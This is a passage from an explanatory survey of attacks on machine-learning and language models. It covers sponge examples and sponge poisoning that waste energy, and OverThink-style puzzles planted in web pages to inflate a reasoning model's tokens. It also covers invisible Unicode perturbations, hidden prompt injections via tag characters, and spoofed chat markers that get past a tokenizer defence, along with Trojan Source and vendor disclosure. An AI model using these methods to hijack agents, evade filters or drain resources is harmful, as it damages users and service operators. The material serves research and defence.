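This explanation led to two much simpler attacks. One picks the images that take the most computation to process from an existing collection of photographs, which look innocent. The other draws every pixel from a very narrow range of brightness, so that the image is almost plain. On ResNet-18, 59% of activations were non-zero for ordinary photographs, 67% for both of the original attacks, 68% for the selected photographs and 71% for the nearly plain images. On the other networks, the plain images did about as well as the original attacks, or slightly worse, but took a fraction of the computation to make. The success of this crude method is good evidence for the explanation. Müller and Quiring also suggest that where a system mostly processes flat images, defenders can restore some of the zero activations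 by training it further on them.

### A limit on cost per query

Shumailov and colleagues proposed a simple defence. Before releasing a model, the developer measures the time or energy that ordinary inputs need and sets a cut-off. If a query exceeds the cut-off, the system stops and returns an error. Limiting the number of queries isn't enough, because sponge examples make each query use more time or energy.

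The cut-off works well against battery drain, where the owner loses little if a strange request fails. The developer still has to choose its level, since a low cut-off rejects legitimate but unusual texts, such as a list of chemical names, and a high one lets an attacker waste time and energy up to that limit.

In a real-time system, the cut-off replaces a late answer with no answer. If a car stops analysing a camera image after 100 milliseconds, it still hasn't detected whether there is a pedestrian in it. Shumailov and colleagues therefore recommended that engineers design such systems for the worst case, a general principle in the group's work, and provide a fallback. They mention draft safety standards under which a car that can't interpret its surroundings slows to a stop in its lane and alerts the driver. This fallback doesn't help if the attacker's goal is to stop the car, which it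 may be.

### Building the waste into the model

A sponge example affects one query, but *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) moved the attack to training, so that the finished model wastes energy on every input. The attacker, who needs to control only a few model updates, might be a company that trains models for others or a participant in federated learning, in which many devices jointly train a model by sending in updates.

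The method resembles the Taboo Trap with the sign reversed. Instead of adding a penalty to the loss, it subtracts a reward for activations that aren't zero:

total loss = ordinary loss − λ Σ φ² / (φ² + σ)

Here φ is an activation, σ a small constant and λ the weight of the reward. Each fraction is 0 when the activation is zero and close to 1 when it is far from zero, so the sum roughly counts the non-zero activations. The formula still includes the ordinary loss, so the model remains accurate and a customer who tests only accuracy won't notice anything.

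Cinà and colleagues report that the attack can almost completely cancel the benefit of hardware that skips zeros. They also found that repairing a poisoned model may cost more than most users can afford. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning*, tried the attack on phones of different generations. Their results suggest that newer processors with built-in accelerators may be more vulnerable than older ones. This is to be expected, because a chip that cannot skip zeros has no savings for the attack to remove.

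Other researchers have found different ways to make a model waste time and energy. Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026) review several of these attacks in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*. One, Phantom Sponges, targets software that draws boxes around objects in a picture. It makes the network propose many overlapping boxes, which the program then spends time sorting out. Another targets networks that stop early when they are confident of an answer. It keeps their confidence low so that they run through every layer.

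Raptis and Stratigopoulos attacked spiking neural networks, whose units send signals only when something happens. On chips designed for these networks, a silent unit uses almost no energy, so energy use depends almost entirely on the input. They multiplied the number of operations by 1.5 to 2.6 by tailoring a change to each input, and the network still gave the same answer at least 98% of the time. This required white-box access and a long computation for each input. A single fixed pattern, which an attacker could add to every input through a tampered sensor driver, multiplied the number of operations by only 1.09 to 1.24. Over months, that increase could still matter for a battery-powered camera.

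### Reasoning models

Large language models brought back the problem of output length on a larger scale. Several attacks from 2024 and 2025 searched for prompts that made the token that ends an answer unlikely, so that the model kept writing. Most of these attacks needed white-box access, and a user could see that the answer was rambling.

Reasoning models make this kind of attack easier to hide, because they write intermediate steps before they answer, and providers often don't show these steps to the user. The models write more steps when a problem seems harder. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) exploits this with puzzles. The attacker tries variants of a puzzle on the target model, or on a similar one, and counts the reasoning tokens each variant causes. The attacker then plants the puzzle that causes the most in a web page, document or code repository that somebody else's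 assistant might read.

In one of their examples, a user asks in what year the first human landed on Mars. The assistant fetches an encyclopedia article in which the attacker has hidden a Markov decision process, a mathematical exercise about choosing actions to collect rewards. The attacker's instructions are to solve it first and to work the word "true" or "false" into the answer depending on the result, without mentioning the exercise. Because the word depends on the result, the model has to do the calculation to follow the instructions, but the answer shows almost no trace of it. The model correctly answers that nobody has landed on Mars, but uses 10,624 reasoning tokens instead of 384.

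The puzzles that used the most reasoning tokens weren't the ones that people find hardest. On average, three models used about 21,000 tokens on a Sudoku and 8,900 on a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suggest that puzzles with many small, checkable steps make a model keep rechecking its work.

Under attack, OpenAI's o1 used 13 times as many reasoning tokens on one set of factual questions and 46 times as many on another. The second figure is higher partly because o1 normally used only about 160 reasoning tokens on those questions. The attack raised this to a little over 7,000 on both sets. Accuracy usually changed by only a few percentage points, though Claude 3.7's fell from 80% to 66% on a set of murder mysteries.

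Puzzles also worked on coding agents, programs that write and test software by themselves. The increase was up to 4.3 times for Codex, 2.8 times for Claude Code and 12.7 times for OpenCode running the Kimi K2.6 model. The resulting software still passed all its tests. Increases in single cases could be much larger, and OpenCode used 9,693 reasoning tokens instead of 215, about 45 times as many, when it was asked to write a blackjack game under attack.

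Newer models were no more resistant. Under attack, GPT-5 used about 3,600 reasoning tokens per question, compared with 2,200 for o3-mini. Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June 2026, used 3,900, compared with 1,700 for Claude 3.7.

In *Inducing Overthink*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) returned to the genetic algorithm. Their program splits mathematics problems into premises and a question, then swaps, deletes and adds parts until the problem no longer makes sense. It scores each result by the length of the model's reasoning and the number of words that show hesitation. A pool of ten problems and five rounds were enough. In one case, 99 input tokens led to 32,768 output tokens, a power of two, which suggests that the model hit a limit and would otherwise have continued.

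Their headline figure, a 26.1-fold increase, compares the longest outputs from one model, DeepSeek-R1. On the same benchmark, the average output of the three other models grew only about fourfold. Problems they evolved on a small open model also worked on larger ones, with increases of 2.3 to 8.1 times on a set of simple arithmetic questions. Kumar and colleagues object that a consistency check would easily catch such mangled problems. A planted puzzle is harder to reject because it makes sense on its own.

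### What token prices and output limits change

In 2021 a provider could model the average efficiency of its hardware and charge a fixed price per query. Anyone who sent a sponge example got more computation than they had paid for. Providers of large language models now generally charge developers by the token, so the sender of the string with slashes pays for sixteen tokens instead of four. The attack still works where a service is free or charges by the request, but elsewhere the attacker pays for most of the extra computation.

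Charging per token is no defence when the attacker writes the text and someone else pays for the reasoning, as with a planted puzzle. Kumar and colleagues point out that many applications are free or charge a flat subscription, so the company behind the application pays. At 10 dollars per million tokens, the price they use for GPT-5, an attack on a single factual question raises the cost of reasoning from about half a cent to under four cents. An attacker who wants to do serious financial damage therefore needs a page that assistants read very often, or an agent that works on long tasks without supervision.

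A cap on output is a version of the 2021 cut-off. It rules out endless answers, but a reasoning model needs long outputs for hard problems, so the cap has to be far above the length of a normal answer. A user who reaches it may also pay for an incomplete or empty response. Kumar and colleagues propose, but didn't test, an alternative that sets the reasoning budget from the user's own question, before the model reads anything a stranger could have written. A question about Mars would then get a small budget whatever the web page contained.

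The team also tested three commercial or open-source guardrails, programs that screen text for malicious instructions. These flagged none of the attacks, since a mathematical exercise breaks no rule. Using another model to filter the retrieved text removed puzzles that the team had woven closely into the subject, but it also removed useful information, which cut accuracy from 60% to 30%. Paraphrasing the text reduced the increase from about sixfold to 1.5 times or less, a better result than the paper's overall verdict of "largely ineffective" implies, though accuracy fell to between 40% and 50%. A defender may have to choose between paying for wasted reasoning and accepting worse answers.

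Prices and caps don't prevent delay. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) describes attacks on robots controlled by models that process images and language, in which the attacker places text where the robot's camera will see it. Ordinary text had no reliable effect. The strongest slowdowns came from text that combined a calculation, an ethical conflict, an instruction to reason and a demand for a particular format. A moving robot can't wait for a long chain of reasoning to reach its cap, so the 2021 advice to provide a fallback applies here too.

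### Sponge examples in threat lists

Security teams often work from published lists of threats, and sponge examples were added to these early. Shumailov and colleagues worked with Microsoft to add them to a catalogue of attacks on machine learning kept by MITRE, an American non-profit. In the current catalogue, ATLAS, the entry *Denial of AI Service* covers overloading a system, including with inputs that cause useless computation. Another entry, *Cost Harvesting*, covers running up the victim's bill through many ordinary queries, a few expensive ones, or prompts that cause agents to waste resources. The last of these is close to what Kumar and colleagues did.

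MITRE's *Resource-Intensive Queries* names sponge examples for vision and language models, and warns that a few queries that need heavy computation may be harder to detect than many that need little. For generative models, it describes long inputs, requests for very long outputs and prompts that need complex reasoning. insidejob's *Resource-Intensive Queries*, an unofficial copy of the entry, gives the reference for these as the Top 10 list of risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. The copy also describes the technique as "theoretically possible" but not publicly demonstrated, which is hard to reconcile with the test on Azure.

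NIST (2025), the American standards institute, lists energy-latency attacks as NISTAML.014 in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It classes them as a form of "availability breakdown", alongside poisoning that makes a model useless, and notes that they need only black-box access. *Denial of AI service*, a page that collects references to this threat from published frameworks, includes an entry for "sponge samples" from the data company Snowflake.

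## How can text that looks normal make a language model fail?

While looking for inputs that waste time, the group discovered by accident that a few Chinese characters in a Russian text could stall a Russian-to-English translation program. According to Anderson, this led his student Nicholas Boucher to study what unusual characters do to language software. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher and colleagues showed that a sentence can look ordinary on screen and still cause a model to mistranslate it or miss an insult in it.

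### What a computer stores and what it displays

A computer stores text as a sequence of numbers. Nearly all modern software follows Unicode, a standard that gives every character its own number. According to Boucher's doctoral thesis, *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (2024), Unicode has 143,859 characters from 154 scripts, along with many control characters, which are instructions about layout. To display a text, software looks up each number, carries out the instructions and draws the remaining characters in the chosen font.

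Computers store text as numbers, and many different sequences of numbers can produce the same picture on screen. Most language models work from the numbers, while a person sees only the picture. An imperceptible perturbation exploits this difference by changing a text's encoding while leaving its appearance the same, or so similar that an average reader won't notice. If the change introduces a character that isn't in the tokenizer's dictionary, that character may become a placeholder meaning "unknown".

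Criminals had used such tricks for years. In July 2000 somebody collected PayPal passwords through a web address that replaced the final "l" with a capital "I". In 2018 the developers of a spam filter discussed extortion emails that contained invisible characters. *Fall of Giants* (2021), by Luca Pajola and Mauro Conti, identified 24 invisible characters and used them against commercial text-analysis services. It came out two months before *Bad Characters*, which also covered three other kinds of change.

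### Four kinds of hidden change

Unicode has several invisible formatting characters, such as the zero-width space. If an attacker puts one after the "t" in "father", a reader still sees "father", but the tokenizer may split the word into "fat" and "her". Given a sentence altered this way, a translation model published by Facebook produced a French sentence about body fat.

Homoglyphs are different characters that look alike, such as the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "a". When Boucher and colleagues used Google Translate to translate "paypal" into Russian, it correctly returned "PayPal". With a Cyrillic "a" in place of the Latin one, it returned the Russian word for "father".

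Reorderings use the control characters that let writers mix English with right-to-left languages such as Arabic and Hebrew. Anderson gives the example of an email that asks the recipient to pay $1,000 into account 123. The digits are stored as 321, and a control character makes the screen show them from right to left. Google Translate's Spanish version gave the account number as 321. Models often discard a lone control character, which leaves the digits in their stored order. An attacker can also nest control characters, so that a text of n characters can be stored in 2ⁿ⁻¹ different orders that all look the same, or 512 orders for ten characters.

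Deletions use control characters such as backspace, which Unicode inherited from teletype machines. A letter followed by a backspace disappears from the display but remains in the stored text. Boucher and colleagues added five such pairs to "You are a coward and a fool", and a classifier's toxicity score for the sentence fell from 96.8% to 8.2%. Deletions are harder to use in practice than the other three kinds. Most browsers show traces of them, and most systems leave out deleted text when a user copies a passage, so the attacker usually has to send the text straight to the model.

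### The search for effective changes

The attacker still has to decide which characters to insert and where. Boucher and colleagues used differential evolution, a relative of the genetic algorithm behind the sponge examples. It needs only the model's output, so it works as a black-box attack:

1. The program creates 32 random candidates. Each is a list of numbers that specify a few changes and their positions in the text.
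2. It applies each candidate to the text, runs the result through the model and scores the output. For translation, the score is the number of single-character edits between the new output and the original one.
3. For each candidate it builds a challenger from three others, a, b and c. Some of the challenger's numbers come from the formula a + F × (b − c), where F is a constant, and the rest from the old candidate.
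4. It keeps whichever of the two scores higher, and repeats the process for up to ten rounds.

The kind of attack depends on the score the program uses. The program can search for changes that bring the output closer to an answer the attacker wants, or for changes that slow the model down. When it searched for slowdowns, it found sponge examples that at least doubled the translator's running time and still looked like normal sentences.

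An attacker can often succeed without the search, though it helps. When Boucher made examples by hand, the first or second random attempt tended to work, particularly on classifiers, which have only a few possible answers.

The researchers allowed up to five changes, counting each inserted character, replaced character, reordering or deletion as one. A stronger attack on a photograph usually causes more visible damage, but an attacker can add hundreds of invisible characters to text without the reader seeing any difference. The title of *Bad Characters* contains a thousand invisible characters.

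### Results by task

As an example, Boucher adds more and more invisible characters to the sentence "And I think about my father" and runs it through Facebook's English-to-French translator. BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, scores the output from 0 to 100 by comparing it with a human translation.

| Changes | BLEU | Meaning of the French output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | And I think about my father |
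| 1 | 19.3 | Roughly, that it is the end of the road for my father |
| 2 | 12.4 | Worry about my body fat |
| 3 | 1.9 | One person's soul should not be confused with another's |
| 4 | 1.9 | "Parent" over and over |
| 5 | 0.9 | "And" dozens of times, then stray letters |

The single change split "about" into "a" and "bout", and *bout* is French for "end". With three changes, the translation was still fluent but was unrelated to the original. A fluent mistranslation is more dangerous than gibberish because a reader who knows only French would have no reason to doubt it.

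Average translation quality over 500 sentences also fell as the number of changes grew, for all four kinds of change. Google Translate and Microsoft's Azure translator were vulnerable too. Examples made for one also worked against the other, so an attacker could prepare a text on one service and use it against another. The tests on these commercial services used only twenty sentences and three rounds of search, because each query cost money.

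The other tasks involved classification. In textual entailment, the model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In named-entity recognition, it labels words as names of people, places and so on. The table gives the best results with up to five changes.

| Task | Publisher of the model | Sentences | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic-content detection | IBM | 250 | Performance fell by up to 75% |
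| Entailment, attacker picks the answer | Facebook | 100 | Up to 80.0% success |
| Named entities, attacker picks the label | HuggingFace | 500 | Up to 90.2% success |
| Emotion in a sentence, attacker picks the label | HuggingFace | 500 | Up to 79.2% success |

The success rates for attacks that aimed for a particular answer look higher than they should. The entailment test used each of the three possible answers as the target in turn, so an attacker who changed nothing would have succeeded about a third of the time. The named-entity test was also generous, because it counted an attack as successful if any one fragment of the sentence received the chosen label. When the attacker wasn't aiming for a particular answer, a single change considerably reduced accuracy on entailment. Google's Perspective, a service that websites use to detect abusive comments, was also vulnerable in a test with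 fifty sentences.

Many services return only the model's answer, without a confidence score. The attack worked almost as well without these scores, succeeding 79.6% of the time on entailment.

Boucher and colleagues concluded that one change can seriously harm a vulnerable model and three can make most models useless. The one clear exception was invisible characters, which had no effect on IBM's classifier or either HuggingFace model. Boucher thinks the training data may have contained such characters or, more likely in IBM's case, that the tokenizer discarded them. If so, some developers had already blocked one kind of attack, perhaps unintentionally, but the other three kinds still worked on the same models.

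With ten changes, the hidden attacks on entailment were about as effective as five earlier methods that rely on visible misspellings or substitute words.

Other researchers soon used the method. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) applied it to systems that check claims against written evidence, aiming to hide that evidence. The search often altered the names and main verbs that mattered most to the claim. These changes misled the classifier that judged the evidence and made the right documents harder to retrieve. According to the paper, the attack works mainly by disrupting tokenization.

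Boucher's main worry was content moderation. A government could incite violence against a minority in a language that a social media company's staff don't speak. The moderators would depend on machine translation and toxicity filters, and hidden characters could defeat both without making the message harder for its intended audience to read.

### Cleaning the input

The group's project page, *Most Text-Based ML Systems Are Broken*, compares these attacks to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers learned to sanitise what users type, removing or neutralising anything dangerous before the system processes it. The page recommends sanitising the input to language models too.

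Each kind of change needs a different defence. Invisible characters are the easiest to handle, because most applications can delete them. Deletions are nearly as easy, since few legitimate inputs contain a backspace. The software can apply the deletion before it passes the text to the model, or warn the user.

Removing the control characters only from the model's input does not stop a reordering attack. In the bank example, this would leave the digits 321, which is the mistake the attacker wants. The software should instead put the stored characters in the order they appear on screen. Alternatively, it can also remove the control characters from the text the user sees, so that the user sees 321 too.

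Homoglyphs are the hardest to deal with. A developer can replace rare characters with their common lookalikes, but Unicode is so large that a complete list would be daunting to compile. Boucher suggests looking for words that mix alphabets, because people often use Russian and English words in the same sentence but rarely combine Cyrillic and Latin letters in one word. If the software discards such words, though, an attacker can make any word vanish by changing one letter in it. Converting the word to whichever alphabet it mostly uses is safer. This doesn't help with lookalikes in the same alphabet, such as the capital "I" in the false PayPal address.

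Better tokenizers alone would not solve the problem. A developer could add every invisible character to the dictionary, but the model would have seen few sentences containing them. Reordered text would still reach the model in the wrong order.

### Reading the text from a picture

The attacks depend on a difference between the stored text and how it looks, so a defender can base the model's input on how the text looks. Software draws the text as an image and then reads it back with optical character recognition (OCR), the technology that converts scanned pages into text. This removes the hidden characters, and the developer doesn't have to retrain the model.

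Boucher and colleagues tested OCR as a defence on the 500 altered sentences of each kind that they had made for Facebook's translator. It stopped all the attacks that used invisible characters, reorderings or deletions, and most of those that used homoglyphs. However, OCR's own mistakes lowered the BLEU score on unaltered text by 6.2%, and running it takes extra computation.

Two years later, members of the group attacked this defence themselves. In *When Vision Fails*, Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023) used combining marks, which are Unicode characters that add an accent or similar sign to the letter before them. Writers need them for many languages, but Unicode lets anyone put any mark on any letter. A few odd accents barely bother a human reader, but they make small changes to the image that a vision model processes, much like those in an ordinary adversarial example.

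The search again used differential evolution, with up to five marks per text and 500 texts for each setting. Two systems used TrOCR, a Microsoft OCR model, to protect the Facebook translator and the IBM classifier from the earlier study. A third translated directly from images of text. The fourth used CANINE, a Google model that learns from individual Unicode characters without a dictionary.

| System | Measure | No marks | Five marks |
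|---|---|---|---|
| Translator behind TrOCR | Translation quality | 60.9 | 24.2 |
| Toxicity classifier behind TrOCR | Correct answers | 87.6% | 31.8% |
| Translator that works from images | Translation quality | 57.9 | 24.5 |
| Question answering with CANINE | Agreement with the right answer | 67.6 | 5.0 |

Two marks were enough to bring the toxicity classifier below 50%, worse than tossing a coin.

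To check that people could still read the texts, the researchers recruited 194 Americans online. Between 93% and 98% of them retyped the sample sentences correctly. On six sentences that the protected classifier had misclassified, at least 93.8% judged correctly whether the sentence was toxic. The test used short, hand-picked sentences, so it doesn't show how tiring it would be to read a long document full of stray accents.

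The marks are visible, so this attack lacks the main advantage of the earlier ones. It suits someone who wants to get past an automatic filter and doesn't mind if people notice the marks. Boucher and colleagues also describe a use on paper. A legal team that has to hand over documents could print them with stray marks so that the other side's scanning software misreads the text and nobody can search it.

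The paper proposes removing combining marks from the input before the software draws the text. It states that this fully stops the attack, and gives a filter for one block of 112 characters, which includes all the marks in the experiments. The paper also mentions that Unicode has 256 combining marks in total, so a careful developer should filter the others too. Deleting accents does harm where they change the meaning of words. The paper's second choice is to train the model on attacked examples, but the model may then learn to accept characters that people can no longer read.

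### Search engines

Invisible characters also affect search. Before the researchers reported the problem, a Google search for "The meaning of life" returned about 990 million results, while the same words with 250 invisible characters added returned none.

Boucher, Pajola and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Big Brother*, explain how a propagandist could use this. Suppose someone selling a useless drug builds several websites that praise it, with the same hidden change in every mention of the drug's name, then advertises it on social media under the altered name. A cautious customer copies the name into a search engine, which looks for that exact sequence of characters and finds only the seller's pages. Anyone who types the name by hand gets the ordinary results, so critics are unlikely to come across the false pages. According to Light Blue Touchpaper's *How to Spread Disinformation with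 Unicode*, genuine medical sources would normally drown out such sites.

The trick works only if an ordinary search misses the altered page and an altered search finds it. To test this, the researchers copied 100 articles from Simple Wikipedia, an encyclopedia in basic English, and published each on their own website in eight versions, one unaltered and seven with different hidden changes. Getting the search engines to list the pages was difficult, and after a year Google still hadn't included them all. In the table, "hidden" means that a normal search didn't return the altered page among the first results, and "found" means that a search with the same alteration did return it.

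| Version of the article | Google: hidden | Google: found | Bing: hidden | Bing: found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% | 39% | 2% | 98% |
| Zero-width space | 100% | 45% | 100% | 87% |
| Zero-width non-joiner | 1% | 45% | 100% | 93% |
| Zero-width joiner | 2% | 34% | 100% | 73% |
| Homoglyphs | 100% | 97% | 100% | 71% |
| Reordering | 100% | 98% | 79% | 100% |

On Google, homoglyphs and reorderings worked almost perfectly for both purposes. Google apparently ignored the two kinds of joiner, one of which had made the results for "The meaning of life" disappear, which suggests it had fixed that case but not the general problem. Ignoring joiners probably also explains the low figure for unaltered articles, since Google would have treated the unaltered version and the two with joiners as duplicates and shown only one. Bing seemed to have no defence against any of the changes. Elasticsearch,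 an open-source search engine that many websites use, missed nearly all the altered pages in normal searches and found 99% of them in altered ones, except those with zero-width spaces, which it couldn't find at all.

These searches covered only the researchers' own site. The researchers also altered 100 ordinary questions on the open web and compared the results with those for the original wording. Nine reordering changes replaced nearly all the usual results on both Google and Bing. The researchers did not try to promote a false page on the open web, so the drug seller scenario is plausible, but nobody has tested it from start to finish.

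By 2023 Microsoft and Google had added chatbots to their search products, and the team tested these too. Reordering a question's text made both Bing's chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, and Google's Bard cite completely different web pages than they did for the undisguised question. Homoglyphs changed 93% of Bing's citations and all of Bard's, and invisible characters changed between 18% and 37%. The written answers followed the same pattern, so even a leading language model of the time could not reliably interpret disguised questions.

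Software that summarises web pages was also vulnerable. On 500 news articles, hidden changes made the summaries almost entirely different from the originals, even on two models the team had not tuned the attack for. The summary of one altered article, about a director leaving a film, still included her departure but not the film's name, and it began with footage of golden lassos and invisible jets. Grammarly's plagiarism checker recognised none of fifty copied quotations once they contained hidden characters.

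The simplest defence that Boucher and colleagues propose for search engines is to warn users by highlighting suspicious characters in the search box. This takes little effort and leaves the decision to the user, who may have a good reason to search for an unusual character. Cleaning queries and stored pages would protect people better, but the search engine would then have to deal with the homoglyph problem.

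### Hidden instructions for newer models

In 2021, hidden characters mostly caused models to make mistakes. Newer language models can often interpret them, so an attacker can write instructions that people can't see but a model will follow.

This is a form of prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that a model will process. Robust Intelligence (2024), a security company, gives the example of a text for translation containing an instruction to ignore the request and print a taunt. A user who reads the text first will notice the instruction unless it is invisible.

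Unicode contains a complete invisible alphabet, called tag characters. Grasso explains in *Reverse CAPTCHA* that each tag character's number is an ordinary character's number plus a fixed amount. The letter "g", for example, is number 103, and its invisible counterpart is 917,607. Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* shows a pair of square brackets with such text hidden between them. According to an account it quotes, this came to light in January 2024, when Riley Goodside reported that a language model could take instructions from invisible text that a user had pasted into a prompt.

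Grasso discusses a paper that Marcus Graves published in February 2026 on how well models respond to such hidden instructions. The consequences can be more serious than in 2021, because models now act as agents that read web pages and use other software on a user's behalf. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025) tested whether planted text could make an agent leak private information, and used zero-width characters as one way to disguise the instructions. The characters were meant to stop a security filter from recognising suspicious words that the model still had to understand, which is the reverse of their purpose in *Bad Characters*.

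The obvious defence is still a filter that deletes invisible characters before the text reaches the model. It does little harm because readers never see those characters, but it has to cover all the relevant parts of Unicode. Grasso notes that Glassworm, an attack on software suppliers, hid its content in two ranges other than the tag characters, so a filter that removed only tag characters would have missed it.

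Chat models use special markers to separate the user's words from other text. An attacker who writes such a marker into a web page can make the page's contents look like a request from the user. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) describes a tokenizer that treats markers from untrusted sources as ordinary text. It changed nothing on 545 attack-free outputs from the tools that agents use, so it should rarely interfere with normal work.

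But the attackers in the study then tried misspelled markers, for example with the first two letters replaced by "zz". By trying just over a hundred such spellings on each model, they regained most of the success they had lost to the defence. The tokenizer didn't block the misspelled markers because they weren't special tokens, but the models still responded to them. A filter for invisible characters can't stop them either, because they consist of visible letters.

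## How did firms respond to the group's reports of Unicode attacks?

In June 2021 Boucher and Anderson realised that the hidden characters they had used against language models could also deceive programmers. They named this attack Trojan Source. It worked in almost every programming language they tried, so they had to warn many software suppliers at once. The group had also warned the suppliers of the vulnerable language models. Because the two faults were similar, the group could compare how the two sets of suppliers responded.

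### Trojan Source

Programmers write a program's text, called source code, and a compiler translates it into instructions for a machine. Many important programs are open source, so strangers can propose changes to them. The main safeguard is a person who reads each change before accepting it. Trojan Source makes the code that person sees differ from the code the compiler processes.

The attack uses the direction-control characters described above. Compilers reject these in most places but accept them in comments (notes for human readers, which the compiler skips) and strings (text that the program handles as data). In *Trojan Source*, Boucher and Anderson put the characters there so that a line of code appeared on screen rearranged into different but still valid code.

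In one example, a program appears to check whether the user is an administrator before it prints "You are an admin". The check is really inside a comment, so the program prints the message for everybody. In another, a function appears to subtract 50 from Alice's bank balance of 100. The word "return" looks like part of a comment but is really a command that ends the function before the subtraction, so Alice keeps her 100.

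The attack worked in all twelve languages that Boucher and Anderson tested: C, C++, C#, JavaScript, Java, Rust, Go, Python, SQL, Bash, Assembly and Solidity. Only Solidity's compiler had any defence, and it blocked only some of the control characters. In a variant that uses homoglyphs, the attacker defines a function whose name looks the same as a trusted one but contains, for example, a Cyrillic "Н" instead of a Latin "H". This worked in every language except Assembly and Solidity, though Rust's compiler already gave a warning. CVE, the standard public catalogue of software flaws, lists the reordering attack as CVE-2021-42574 and the homoglyph attack as CVE-2021-42694.

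GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, searched more than a billion changes from January to October 2021 to find out whether anyone had already used the trick. It found suspicious control characters in 7,444 of them, but 98.8% of the results were false alarms. The rest included some deliberately obscured JavaScript, which isn't necessarily malicious, and experiments by two organisations that had received the researchers' confidential report and were trying out the attack in public.

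### The 99-day embargo

In coordinated disclosure, researchers tell affected suppliers about a flaw privately and give them time to fix it before publication. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) explains that this lets researchers be open about flaws without helping attackers, as long as the repairs are ready in time. Boucher and Anderson set an embargo of 99 days:

- From 25 July to 4 August 2021 they sent thirteen companies and open-source organisations a two-page summary with suggested defences.
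- On 9 September they asked for help from CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates such reports. It gave them a private message board where suppliers could talk to each other. The number of suppliers eventually reached nineteen.
- On 18 October they obtained the two CVE numbers. They also told a closed mailing list for makers of operating systems, which keeps a secret for at most 14 days.
- On 1 November they published the paper, a website and working examples.

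All nineteen suppliers confirmed receiving the report, and nine committed to releasing a patch. The table shows what some of the best-known projects did.

| Software | Response |
|---|---|
| GitHub, Bitbucket, GitLab (code websites) | Made the control characters visible |
| Visual Studio Code, Emacs (code editors) | Highlighted suspicious characters |
| Rust, GCC (compilers) | Added a warning that is on by default |
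| LLVM (compiler) | Added a check to a separate tool |
| Java | Closed the report as "Not a Bug" |
| Python | Said a later version might address it |
| Go, C# | Made no commitment |

Some of these repairs were partial. GitHub and Bitbucket, for example, did nothing about homoglyphs or invisible characters. Julia's developers, who had received no advance warning, banned the dangerous use of control characters after publication.

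Oracle, which maintains Java, argued that the problem lay in how people review code and that Java doesn't include review tools. Boucher and Anderson prefer protection in the compiler because it covers everyone who uses the language, whatever editor they have. Either the compiler or the editor can block the attack, so the makers of each can leave the work to the other.

### Firms, non-profits and outsourced reports

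*Talking Trojan* (2022) treats the disclosure as a natural experiment, because many suppliers received a report of the same flaw at about the same time. The paper compares firms with non-profits, and suppliers that handled the report themselves with those that outsourced the job.

Some suppliers outsource the handling of vulnerability reports to companies such as HackerOne and BugCrowd, which pass on those that fit a scope agreed with the client. Boucher writes in his thesis that these companies often replied within hours, but closed many of the reports as harmless. They were good at recognising common, easily demonstrated flaws, which Trojan Source was not. The researchers usually made progress once they asked for a review by a full-time employee of the client. Reports to suppliers with their own systems also stalled, and the researchers then found it helped to write to someone they already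 knew at the company. Outsourcing seems to have produced quicker replies, but neither arrangement worked well for an unfamiliar flaw.

Firms and non-profits differed most clearly in whether they paid for reports. Eleven of the nineteen suppliers had bug bounty programmes, which reward people who report flaws. Five paid, in amounts from $525 to $5,000, for a total of $11,232, though two of them had refused at first. The correlation between being a firm and paying was 0.46, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With nineteen organisations, this correlation is barely distinguishable from chance. It is also unsurprising, because volunteer projects rarely have money to give away.

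Willingness to repair the flaw varied, even between teams at the same company. The open-source Rust project was among the most helpful, while Oracle declined to act. Microsoft's Visual Studio Code now highlights the characters used in the attacks, but the researchers got no commitment from Microsoft for C#. Some open-source projects, including GCC, advertised no confidential way to report a flaw. The researchers could reach such projects through companies like Red Hat, which sell open-source operating systems and employ many of the people who maintain the software.

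The disclosure also showed that bounties can discourage cooperation. According to Boucher, companies typically don't pay for flaws reported through CERT/CC, so a researcher who wants money does better to report to each bounty programme separately. Suppliers without a programme then don't learn of the flaw. Boucher recommends that bounty programmes also reward reports made through shared channels.

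Publicity pushes suppliers to finish their fixes and users to install them, but the publicity for *Trojan Source* also revealed who had written it while it was under anonymous review. A leading security conference rejected the paper partly for that reason, although one of its chairs had approved the publication date. Another conference later accepted it.

### The response to Bad Characters

Before publishing *Bad Characters*, the group notified four suppliers of large language systems. Light Blue Touchpaper's *The Dynamics of Industry-wide Disclosure* reports that by the time of a 2022 talk only Google had done anything, though the researchers had since heard that Microsoft was working on a fix. More than two years after the reports, Boucher found virtually no other changes. Google Translate now resisted homoglyphs and invisible characters, but direction-control characters still worked against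 it.

One or two suppliers out of four isn't clearly worse than nine out of nineteen, so the numbers alone are weak evidence of a difference. The difference in speed is stronger evidence. Several toolmakers had fixes ready on the day of publication, while most of the language systems were still vulnerable years later.

The researchers reported the two flaws differently. They sent the *Bad Characters* reports to people they knew at the companies, because they doubted that bounty programmes would accept flaws in machine learning. For Trojan Source, they used bounty programmes, CERT/CC and CVE numbers. Trojan Source also attracted much more press interest. Comparing the firms' responses therefore can't isolate the effect of machine learning. But personal contacts often got stalled Trojan Source reports moving, so the informal route probably doesn't fully explain the difference in responses.

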